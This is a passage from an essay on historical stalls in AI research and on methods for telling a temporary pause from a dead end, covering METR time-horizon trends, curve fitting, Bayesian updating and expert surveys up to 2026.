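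The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, when cheaper general-purpose machines could run the same software, and many companies lost interest in expert systems over the next few years. Each extension of these systems took a lot of skilled work and made the next one harder. This was evidence against relying on hand-written rules, but it didn't prove that such rules couldn't produce general intelligence.

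Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat began in 1984 to write down human common sense, was the longest test of whether more work would help. He first estimated that it would take about 350 person-years. By 2017 it had taken well over 1,000 and produced about 24.5 million rules and facts. Cyc had some commercial uses, but it never became able to learn mostly by reading, which Lenat had hoped would eventually replace writing rules by hand.

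### Temporary stalls and one likely dead end

Each field recovered, but some of the original approaches did not:

| Field | Approximate stall | What ended the stall | What happened to the original approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1966 to the 1980s | Narrower uses, then learning from examples | Learned systems replaced hand-written rules |
| Neural networks | mid-1960s to 1986 | A way to train several layers | It became deep learning |
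| Search-based AI in Britain | 1973 to 1982 | New funding for knowledge-based systems | It survived with better heuristics |
| Expert systems | from the late 1980s | The field moved to learning from data | It survived only in narrow uses |

Hand-written rules are the strongest candidate for a dead end. They failed in machine translation and expert systems for similar reasons, and learning from data eventually worked much better in both. Decades of further effort on Cyc didn't change this. Rules remain useful for tasks that people have already defined exactly, such as calculating tax, but that falls short of the goal of general intelligence.

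Some researchers disagree. Lenat and Gary Marcus argued in 2023 that language models would be more trustworthy if they worked with a system like Cyc, which can show every step of its reasoning. Mathematics offers some support, since models now write proofs that the program Lean checks using exact logical rules designed by people. But Lean needs only a small set of rules, while a system with common sense might need hundreds of millions.

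Language models may also remove the main obstacle to expert systems, which was the work of writing and updating rules by hand. A model can read a manual and write thousands of rules in an afternoon, then update them when the product changes. If this worked well enough to revive expert systems, the dead end would have been writing rules by hand rather than using rules. The revived systems would still depend on deep learning to write their rules.

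### The jump in 2012

In the ImageNet competition, held each year from 2010, programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses for each photograph. The winner's error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won with an error rate of about 15%, while the second-best entry had 26%.

The main ideas behind AlexNet were old. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network of the same general kind to read handwritten digits. That network had fewer than 10,000 weights and took three days to train on about 7,300 images. AlexNet had 60 million weights and learned from 1.2 million photographs, but training took only five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games.

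AlexNet's sudden improvement is an example of a compute overhang. For more than twenty years, chips had become faster and people had put billions of photographs online, but few researchers were using them to train large neural networks. When Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton did so, much of the improvement that might have come gradually arrived in one year. AlexNet also used some newer methods, such as randomly switching off units during training to reduce memorisation, so compute and data don't explain the whole jump. OpenAI's faster progress in 2026, after its long plateau, may be a smaller example.

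A future stall could also build up an overhang, but its size would depend on what caused the stall. Suppose AI lacked one idea, and somebody found it after five years. If compute had kept growing 2.5-fold a year, researchers would have nearly 100 times as much of it as when the stall began. If investors had lost interest and spending had stayed flat, better chips alone would give researchers only about seven times as much compute.

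The overhang of hardware and data before 2012 grew regardless of enthusiasm for AI, because gamers paid for the graphics cards and people uploaded photographs for their own reasons. Today AI companies buy most of the chips designed for AI, so a long stall would probably slow the growth of the hardware that could help end it.

### The warnings of 2018 and 2019

Six years after AlexNet, some researchers expected another AI winter. In May 2018, the AI researcher Filip Piekniewski argued in an essay, "AI Winter Is Well On Its Way", that networks had grown much faster than their abilities and that self-driving cars were doing far worse than their makers had promised.

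Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* collected researchers' concerns about deep learning in 2019. Marcus said the field had become overconfident and needed to change direction. He thought deep learning lacked the common sense to understand a story or tidy a cluttered home. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, worried that almost every new student wanted to work on deep learning. Yoshua Bengio, one of its pioneers, urged young researchers to explore new ideas instead of accepting his own without question.

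Not all of these warnings were forecasts of an imminent stall. Domingos thought deep learning alone could produce another twenty years of advances, and the investor Frank Chen guessed forty. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, said the data supported continued success but nobody could tell how far it would go.

The AI winter that Piekniewski predicted in 2018 didn't come. In 2020, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that a much larger language model could do many tasks without separate training for each, and ChatGPT brought the technology to the public two years later. Piekniewski had pointed to how little researchers seemed to gain from larger networks, but the largest gains came from a kind of model that was still new when he wrote. He was more accurate about self-driving cars, which took years longer than many companies had predicted.

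Progress on Marcus's examples has been mixed. Language models can now discuss a novel in detail, including things the text only implies, but robots still can't reliably tidy an ordinary home. The worry that researchers neglected other approaches is harder to test, because nobody knows what they would have found if more of them had pursued those approaches.

### A short and biased record

Four stalls are too few to establish a pattern, and they weren't independent. Lighthill cited the American review of machine translation as evidence that AI had disappointed people, so one funder's loss of confidence helped to cause another's. The stalls' end dates are also uncertain, because they depend on whether a stall ends with a new idea, new funding or a product that people use.

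Looking only at famous stalls also makes recovery seem more likely than it is, because people mostly remember the approaches that recovered. The stall in neural networks is famous because they later became so important. In his reply to Lighthill, McCarthy listed other approaches that researchers had tried and tentatively rejected, including random search and methods for continuing sequences of symbols. Few people now discuss how long those stalls lasted, because most never ended.

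The field was also much smaller during past stalls. By ALPAC's count, which Hutchins considers too high, American agencies had spent $20 million on machine translation and related subjects in ten years. That is roughly $200 million in today's money, which the AI industry, at $1 trillion a year, spends in under two hours. With so many more people and computers, researchers might find a missing idea sooner than they did in the 1970s. But the industry also has far more to lose if investors leave. A few university groups were able to continue neural network research on small budgets, but nobody could train today's largest models that way.

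## How to tell a pause from a dead end

People learned that earlier stalls were temporary only when they ended, which could take decades. Anyone deciding whether to fund AI research, or how urgently to regulate it, needs some idea much sooner. Looking for the cause of a stall is more useful than extending a graph of past progress. A shortage, a missing idea and a proved limit leave different evidence, while a curve that will soon level off can look almost the same as one that will keep rising.

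### Why early data can't reveal a ceiling

Suppose progress follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a ceiling K:

h(t) = K / (1 + e^(−rt))

Here t is the time since the curve's midpoint, where h is half of K, and r is the early growth rate. Long before the midpoint, the curve is nearly identical to the exponential K × e^(rt). Dividing one by the other gives

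h(t) / (K × e^(rt)) = 1 / (1 + e^(rt)) = 1 − h(t)/K

When a logistic curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is that same percentage below the exponential that matches its early growth. The gap is only 1% at 1% of the ceiling, and 10% at 10% of the ceiling.

If time horizons were going to level off at 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, then when the best model reached 16 hours, unlimited exponential growth would have given 17.8 hours. Nobody could detect that difference, since METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours.

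Combining many models gives a more precise trend, but still not one that lets researchers predict far ahead. If they know the trend to within 30%, seeing no bend rules out only ceilings below about 3.3 times the present level. METR (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, they would reach 3.3 times the present level in less than eight months. Researchers would also have little warning, because a logistic curve with this early growth rate takes only about 14 months to rise from a tenth of its ceiling to half.

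METR doesn't fit a logistic curve to its time horizons because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. It adds that with data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the values can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. This is a good reason not to forecast a particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that there isn't one.

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading models. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, so by its estimate progress had already begun to level off. The best models at that time had time horizons of one and a half to two hours, which implies a ceiling of three or four hours. But METR had measured Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours before the paper came out, and soon afterwards it put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours.

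The logistic curve had matched the earlier data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 instead of 340. But these errors depend mostly on the few models with the longest time horizons, whereas METR fits its line to the logarithm of the time horizon, so every doubling counts equally. Ge and colleagues accept that the two curves aren't directly comparable. They say they wanted to show how fragile forecasts of exponential growth are, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

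They also argue that a series of S-shaped curves can look like one exponential. Suppose one technique multiplies the time horizon by ten over three years and then stops helping, and a second technique then does the same over the next three. On a logarithmic chart, progress could look like a nearly straight line for six years, even though each technique helped for only three. The line would continue only if somebody found a third technique, and the chart could not show whether that would happen.

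Ge and colleagues fitted a model of this kind with separate S-shaped curves for base models and reasoning, and put the midpoint of the first in November 2024 and of the second in June 2026. But OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall quickly again in 2026, which doesn't fit a single curve for base models. The argument about needing new techniques still holds, because it doesn't depend on the model's assumption that each technique has only one period of growth.

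### When the test runs out of hard questions

Scores on a benchmark can also flatten because models have solved nearly all of it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that somebody then makes a harder test, but its scores aren't comparable with the old ones, so there is no long-term trend to follow. METR's time horizon was meant to solve this by measuring every task in the same unit.

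But time horizons become unreliable once models can do most of the longest tasks, because METR needs enough failures to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Of the 228 tasks in the version METR introduced in January 2026, only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured how long people took on five of those and estimated the times for the rest.

With so few hard tasks, choices in the analysis matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. Such a correction makes growth look slower even though no model has changed. The uncertainty can also make progress look faster than it is. Lee points out that after Claude Opus 4.6, nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

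To distinguish saturation from a stall, researchers can look at the tasks that models still fail. On a saturated test, models fail only a few questions, many of them faulty or ambiguous, and newer models still beat older ones on harder tests. In a stall, successive models keep failing many tasks that people can do.

The time a task takes people can also be an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An AI that improved steadily would seem to speed up as it moved from 2-minute to 30-minute tasks, then slow down again.

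Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that time horizons have grown exponentially. Their result matters more for future measurements, as testers add longer tasks. If difficulty rises unusually fast between, say, week-long and month-long tasks, time horizons could almost stop growing in that range even while models keep improving at the usual rate.

### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful public comparison of growth curves. It covers eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a particular date. A flexible curve can always fit past data well, so Epoch AI tested how well each one predicted later results. It fitted the curves to the earliest data, scored their predictions for the next six months, then added another result and repeated the process.

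Epoch AI compared how well different curves predicted progress on four measures: its own capability index, METR's time horizon, a combination of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. Progress had clearly sped up on the first three. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves predicted individual measures nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine the exact growth rate.

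On WeirdML, a single straight line made the best predictions. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on the test's conditions, which give models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect. The three measures that accelerated consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

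This is strong evidence that those three measures hadn't stalled by April 2026, but it is only weak evidence about an eventual ceiling, because none of the eight curves levels off. Five can only speed up or hold steady, and just two allow growth to be slower in a later period than in an earlier one. A test to detect the start of a stall would also need curves with a ceiling, even though early data couldn't show where that ceiling was.

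### Time horizons in 2026

METR's January revision changed its estimates of how quickly time horizons double:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figures in the first row agree partly because METR reused its old results for pre-2023 models. In the other rows, progress looks about a fifth faster, mainly because METR changed the tasks. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper. A new set of tasks could just as easily cause an apparent slowdown of that size, so such a slowdown wouldn't be good evidence of a stall.

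Errors in estimates of how long people need for each task seem to matter less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler accounted for tasks that few people had attempted or nobody had completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error could make the time horizons themselves 2.3 times too long or too short.

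This is reassuring for anyone trying to detect a stall, because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate, but an error that grows with task length would affect it. METR may have introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people, who finish them faster. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

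METR published a larger update on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

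These results show that progress on checkable tasks hadn't stalled by November 2026. They can't show whether progress on judgement has stalled, because that would require results from several generations of models on the same tasks. METR could find out by giving next year's models the same assignments and having staff grade the work without knowing which model did it.

OpenAI's figures on its own research come closer to measuring a trend in real work. OpenAI reports that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks in March 2026 and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. If researchers gave the agents similar kinds of work in both months, this suggests that the time horizon on real research, at these fairly low success rates, more than doubled in seven months.

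Forecasts based on trend lines have recently been wrong in both directions. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra expected the best 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to be 24 hours by the end of the year, slightly above the long-run trend. A month later, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached half that, and she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* why she now thought her forecast was too low.

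The surprise was even larger on a test where models must answer without writing out any steps. Researchers who had extended the trend up to April 2026 expected time horizons on this test to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model probably reached 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, though the estimate is rough because the model solved so much of the test. By contrast, Naam calculates that the forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high for real work inside AI companies. All three forecasts extended a trend, so their errors show that the accuracy of this method depends heavily on the kind of task.

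### Measures without a maximum score

Researchers can avoid saturation by counting things that have no maximum, such as discoveries or sales. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) checked public records of new discoveries for a change of pace around January 2026. As quoted by Human Progress in *public cyber vulnerability discoveries have accelerated sharply*, METR found that people and AI were discovering security flaws much faster and mathematical results somewhat faster, but it found no dramatic acceleration in optimisations, such as more efficient versions of known algorithms.

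AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. The count also leaves out anything companies keep secret. In mathematics, the August result is already out of date. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November. Other major proofs followed.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd also looks at revenue and the price of computing power. He calls revenue his favourite benchmark because it is the hardest to game. Combined revenue at the leading companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and in early 2026 it was growing at a rate of eightfold a year. The rental price of AI chips usually falls by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in the four months before he wrote.

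Todd was looking for an acceleration, but the same measures could help reveal a stall. If models stopped becoming more useful, revenue growth would eventually slow and chip rental would become cheaper. But customers may take years to make full use of the models they already have, so revenue could keep growing long after research had stalled. Revenue could also fall in a recession while models were still improving.

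### Evidence for each cause

Even a clear measurement of a stall doesn't show why progress stopped. The table below lists what researchers should expect for each cause.

| Possible cause | Sign of a temporary stall | Sign of a dead end | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling returns from pretraining | A larger model reaches the loss that the scaling law predicts | Well-run larger models at several companies miss the prediction, and new methods don't help | Developers, or outsiders if developers publish loss and compute |
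| Scarce data | Models learn as much from synthetic data or experience as from new text | Every substitute stops helping before models reach the goal | Developers, and universities on a smaller scale |
| Limits on chips, power or money | Progress resumes when supply grows or prices fall | Each improvement still costs more than it is worth after decades of cheaper computing | Chip makers, investors and customers |
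| Tasks that no program can check | A new training recipe or better grader raises the level at which training flattens out | Experts agree on what good work is, but no recipe or grader raises that level | Developers and experts in each profession |
| A missing ability | A larger model, more varied data or better memory removes the failure | The failure persists across sizes, data and architectures, while a different kind of system succeeds | Independent testers |
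| A proved ceiling | Real systems don't meet the theorem's assumptions | The theorem covers real systems and typical cases of the task | Mathematicians and computer scientists |
| Exhausted ideas | Neglected ideas still bring gains when somebody tests them at scale | Many different ideas bring nothing, and another paradigm overtakes deep learning | The whole field, over many years |

For pretraining, the most informative test is to write down the predicted loss before training a larger model. If the model reaches that loss, returns are falling no faster than expected, and developers can decide whether the next step is worth the cost. If it doesn't, they still have to rule out ordinary mistakes, such as poor data or a software fault. Outsiders can't run this test, but they could check the results if more companies published their losses, as OpenAI has asked them to do.

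Even if the scaling law continues to hold, more pretraining could be nearly useless because the loss might be close to its irreducible limit. Developers should therefore also check whether lowering the loss still brings new abilities. If it doesn't, pretraining has reached a practical dead end.

A ceiling fitted to a reinforcement learning curve applies only to the training recipe that produced it, so one flat curve is little evidence of a lasting limit. A better test would be to give ten independent teams the same model and amount of compute, and ask each to raise the level at which training flattens out. If all ten failed after trying very different methods, a lasting limit would become more likely. Their failure would be much weaker evidence if they had all tried small variations of one method.

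Testing several architectures helps show whether a failure comes from the transformer or from something broader. But models trained on the same web text may all fail because of what that text leaves out. Similarly, the London forecaster would have missed the winter with any flexible curve, because the readings stopped in June. Testers therefore need to vary the data and the architecture separately.

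Anyone who claims that deep learning has reached a dead end also needs to show that some other system can do the task. Otherwise, the task may be impossible, as some of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were. Human success would show only that the task is possible. A symbolic program that used little compute and succeeded where large neural networks kept failing would be much better evidence that deep learning was the wrong method.

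Experiments can't prove that deep learning is exhausted, because the next idea might work. As more ideas fail, researchers can only become more confident that it is. Even if another paradigm overtook deep learning, that would show only that the new approach was better, since deep learning might have reached the same goal later.

### Updating a probability

Bayes' rule shows how much each observation should change someone's opinion. It works most easily with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

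new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if true ÷ chance of the observation if false)

Suppose pretraining loss has been flat for two years, and an investor thinks there is a 20% chance that pretraining has reached a dead end. The odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. She then makes three observations, one after another. All of the numbers are illustrative:

| Observation | Chance if temporary | Chance if a dead end | Probability of a dead end afterwards |
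|---|---|---|---|
| Another flat year, in which nobody trains a larger model | 90% | 100% | 22% |
| A much larger model misses its predicted loss | 20% | 80% | 53% |
| A new method lets a similar model reach the predicted loss | 40% | 4% | 10% |

The flat year hardly changes the researcher's opinion, because the loss would probably have stayed flat whether progress had paused or reached a dead end. The larger model's failure changes her opinion much more, because the model should have succeeded if the scaling law still held. The new method then makes a dead end less likely than she thought at the start.

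Suppose instead that after the first larger model failed, a second company's larger model failed too. If the two failures were independent, the investor could multiply the odds by four again, raising the probability of a dead end to 82%. But both companies might have trained on the same poor data. If that made the second failure only 1.5 times as likely in a dead end as in a temporary stall, the probability would rise to 63%.

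The hardest part is choosing the chances. Someone who believed that large training runs often fail for ordinary reasons might say that a temporary stall had a 60% chance of producing the missed prediction, not 20%. The second observation would raise the probability of a dead end from 22% to only 27%. Two people can agree on every result and still disagree about whether pretraining is at a dead end. Writing down the chances before the experiment would at least show them where they disagree.

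### How long a stall might last

A simple rule gives a forecast even when nobody knows the cause. If a stall has lasted for a time t, the probability that it will last at least another k × t is

P = 1 / (1 + k)

The physicist J. Richard Gott popularised this way of reasoning in 1993. It assumes that people are equally likely to observe the stall at any point in its life. A stall that has lasted t years will last at least another k × t years only if they are observing it in the first 1/(1 + k) of its total length, and the chance of that is 1/(1 + k). A three-year-old stall therefore has a 50% chance of lasting at least another three years, a 25% chance of lasting at least another nine, and a 10% chance of lasting at least another 27.

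OpenAI's pretraining plateau was almost three years old in December 2025. Under the rule, it had only about an 8% chance of ending within three months, but the loss began to fall quickly early in 2026. One surprise doesn't refute that estimate, but it shows that the rule leaves out inside knowledge. People at OpenAI knew that the company was about to use two years of accumulated research in a large new model.

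The assumption of a random moment is doubtful because people ask about stalls when a new model disappoints them, which may be early in the pause, or when money runs out, which may be much later. The rule also doesn't fit the usual meaning of a stall. After six months without progress, it gives a 50% chance that the pause will last another six months, but many pauses of that length are just gaps between major releases. By the time people agree that a pause is a stall, it has already lasted longer than most pauses.

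The rule also gives the same forecast for all stalls of the same age, whatever their cause. If a shortage of chips will end when a new factory opens in four years, knowing how long the shortage has lasted barely improves the forecast. If a three-year-old stall has a 20% chance of being permanent, it has at least a 20% chance of lasting another century, but the rule gives about 3%. The rule is therefore best as a starting point when nobody has better evidence, and people should abandon it once they have identified a likely cause.

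### Progressive and degenerating research

The philosopher Imre Lakatos offered a test that doesn't depend on a graph. He described science as a competition between research programmes, each with a core of ideas that its supporters won't give up. When a prediction fails, they protect the core by changing another assumption. Lakatos thought this was reasonable as long as the changes led to new predictions and at least some of those came true. He called a programme that met this standard progressive, and one that only explained its failures after they happened degenerating.

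For example, when Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846 they found Neptune close to where they had calculated it would be. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, so they proposed another planet, called Vulcan. Nobody ever found it, and Einstein's new theory of gravity later explained Mercury's orbit.

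The core idea of deep learning is that large neural networks trained by gradient descent on large amounts of data will keep gaining abilities. By Lakatos's standard, the programme looked progressive in 2026. Developers had used scaling laws to predict the losses of larger models before training them. Reinforcement learning began as an addition to pretraining and led to results few people had expected, such as new mathematical proofs.

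Signs of degeneration would include supporters blaming each disappointing model on a different special problem, or redefining success after every result. OpenAI holds that a slower fall in loss may bring larger gains in intelligence. This view would become the same kind of excuse if the company didn't say in advance which gains to expect. It has partly done so by naming a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 for its next set of transformative abilities, but it would also have to name the abilities to make this a proper test.

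The same test should apply to the critics' programmes. LeCun made a bold prediction that text alone could never teach a model what happens to an object on a moving table, and it failed. Marcus correctly expected reasoning models to advance most in mathematics and programming. A critic who names a new missing ability after each success, without saying what would count as having it, is also explaining failures after they happen.

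Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover, so his test can't identify a dead end with certainty. Neural network research would probably have failed it in the 1970s. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that the test has no time limit, so it gives scientists no clear guidance on when to quit. The test can still help funders divide their money, for example by supporting several small rivals when the main programme has stopped producing successful predictions.

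### What experts have said

Surveys of experts can't settle the question either, partly because their questions differ. For a report published in March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 475 people, mostly academics, whether scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI. About 76% said this was unlikely or very unlikely.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able, without human help, to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For machines that could fully automate every occupation, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116.

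The two results are compatible, because someone could believe that scaling current methods will never be enough and also that researchers will find a better method by 2047. The AAAI question was about one way of reaching AGI and had no deadline, while Grace and colleagues allowed any method. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, yet their dates for the two are 69 years apart, so the answers depend heavily on the wording.

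Neither survey asked whether progress would stall. A forecast such as 2047 could reflect an expectation of steady progress towards a very demanding goal, or of a long stall followed by a breakthrough. The AAAI respondents may also have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included reinforcement learning, which has since become a much larger part of training. Both groups answered before most of the recent progress in mathematics, and some might answer differently now.

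A more useful survey would ask respondents for the probability that no AI system will improve on a particular result within three years. The result would come from a test with plenty of room for improvement, and the question would specify how much compute developers must use. Respondents would also be asked what they thought would end the stall: more chips, more data, a new training method or a different paradigm. Researchers could check the probabilities after three years and compare the suggested remedies with whatever restarted progress.
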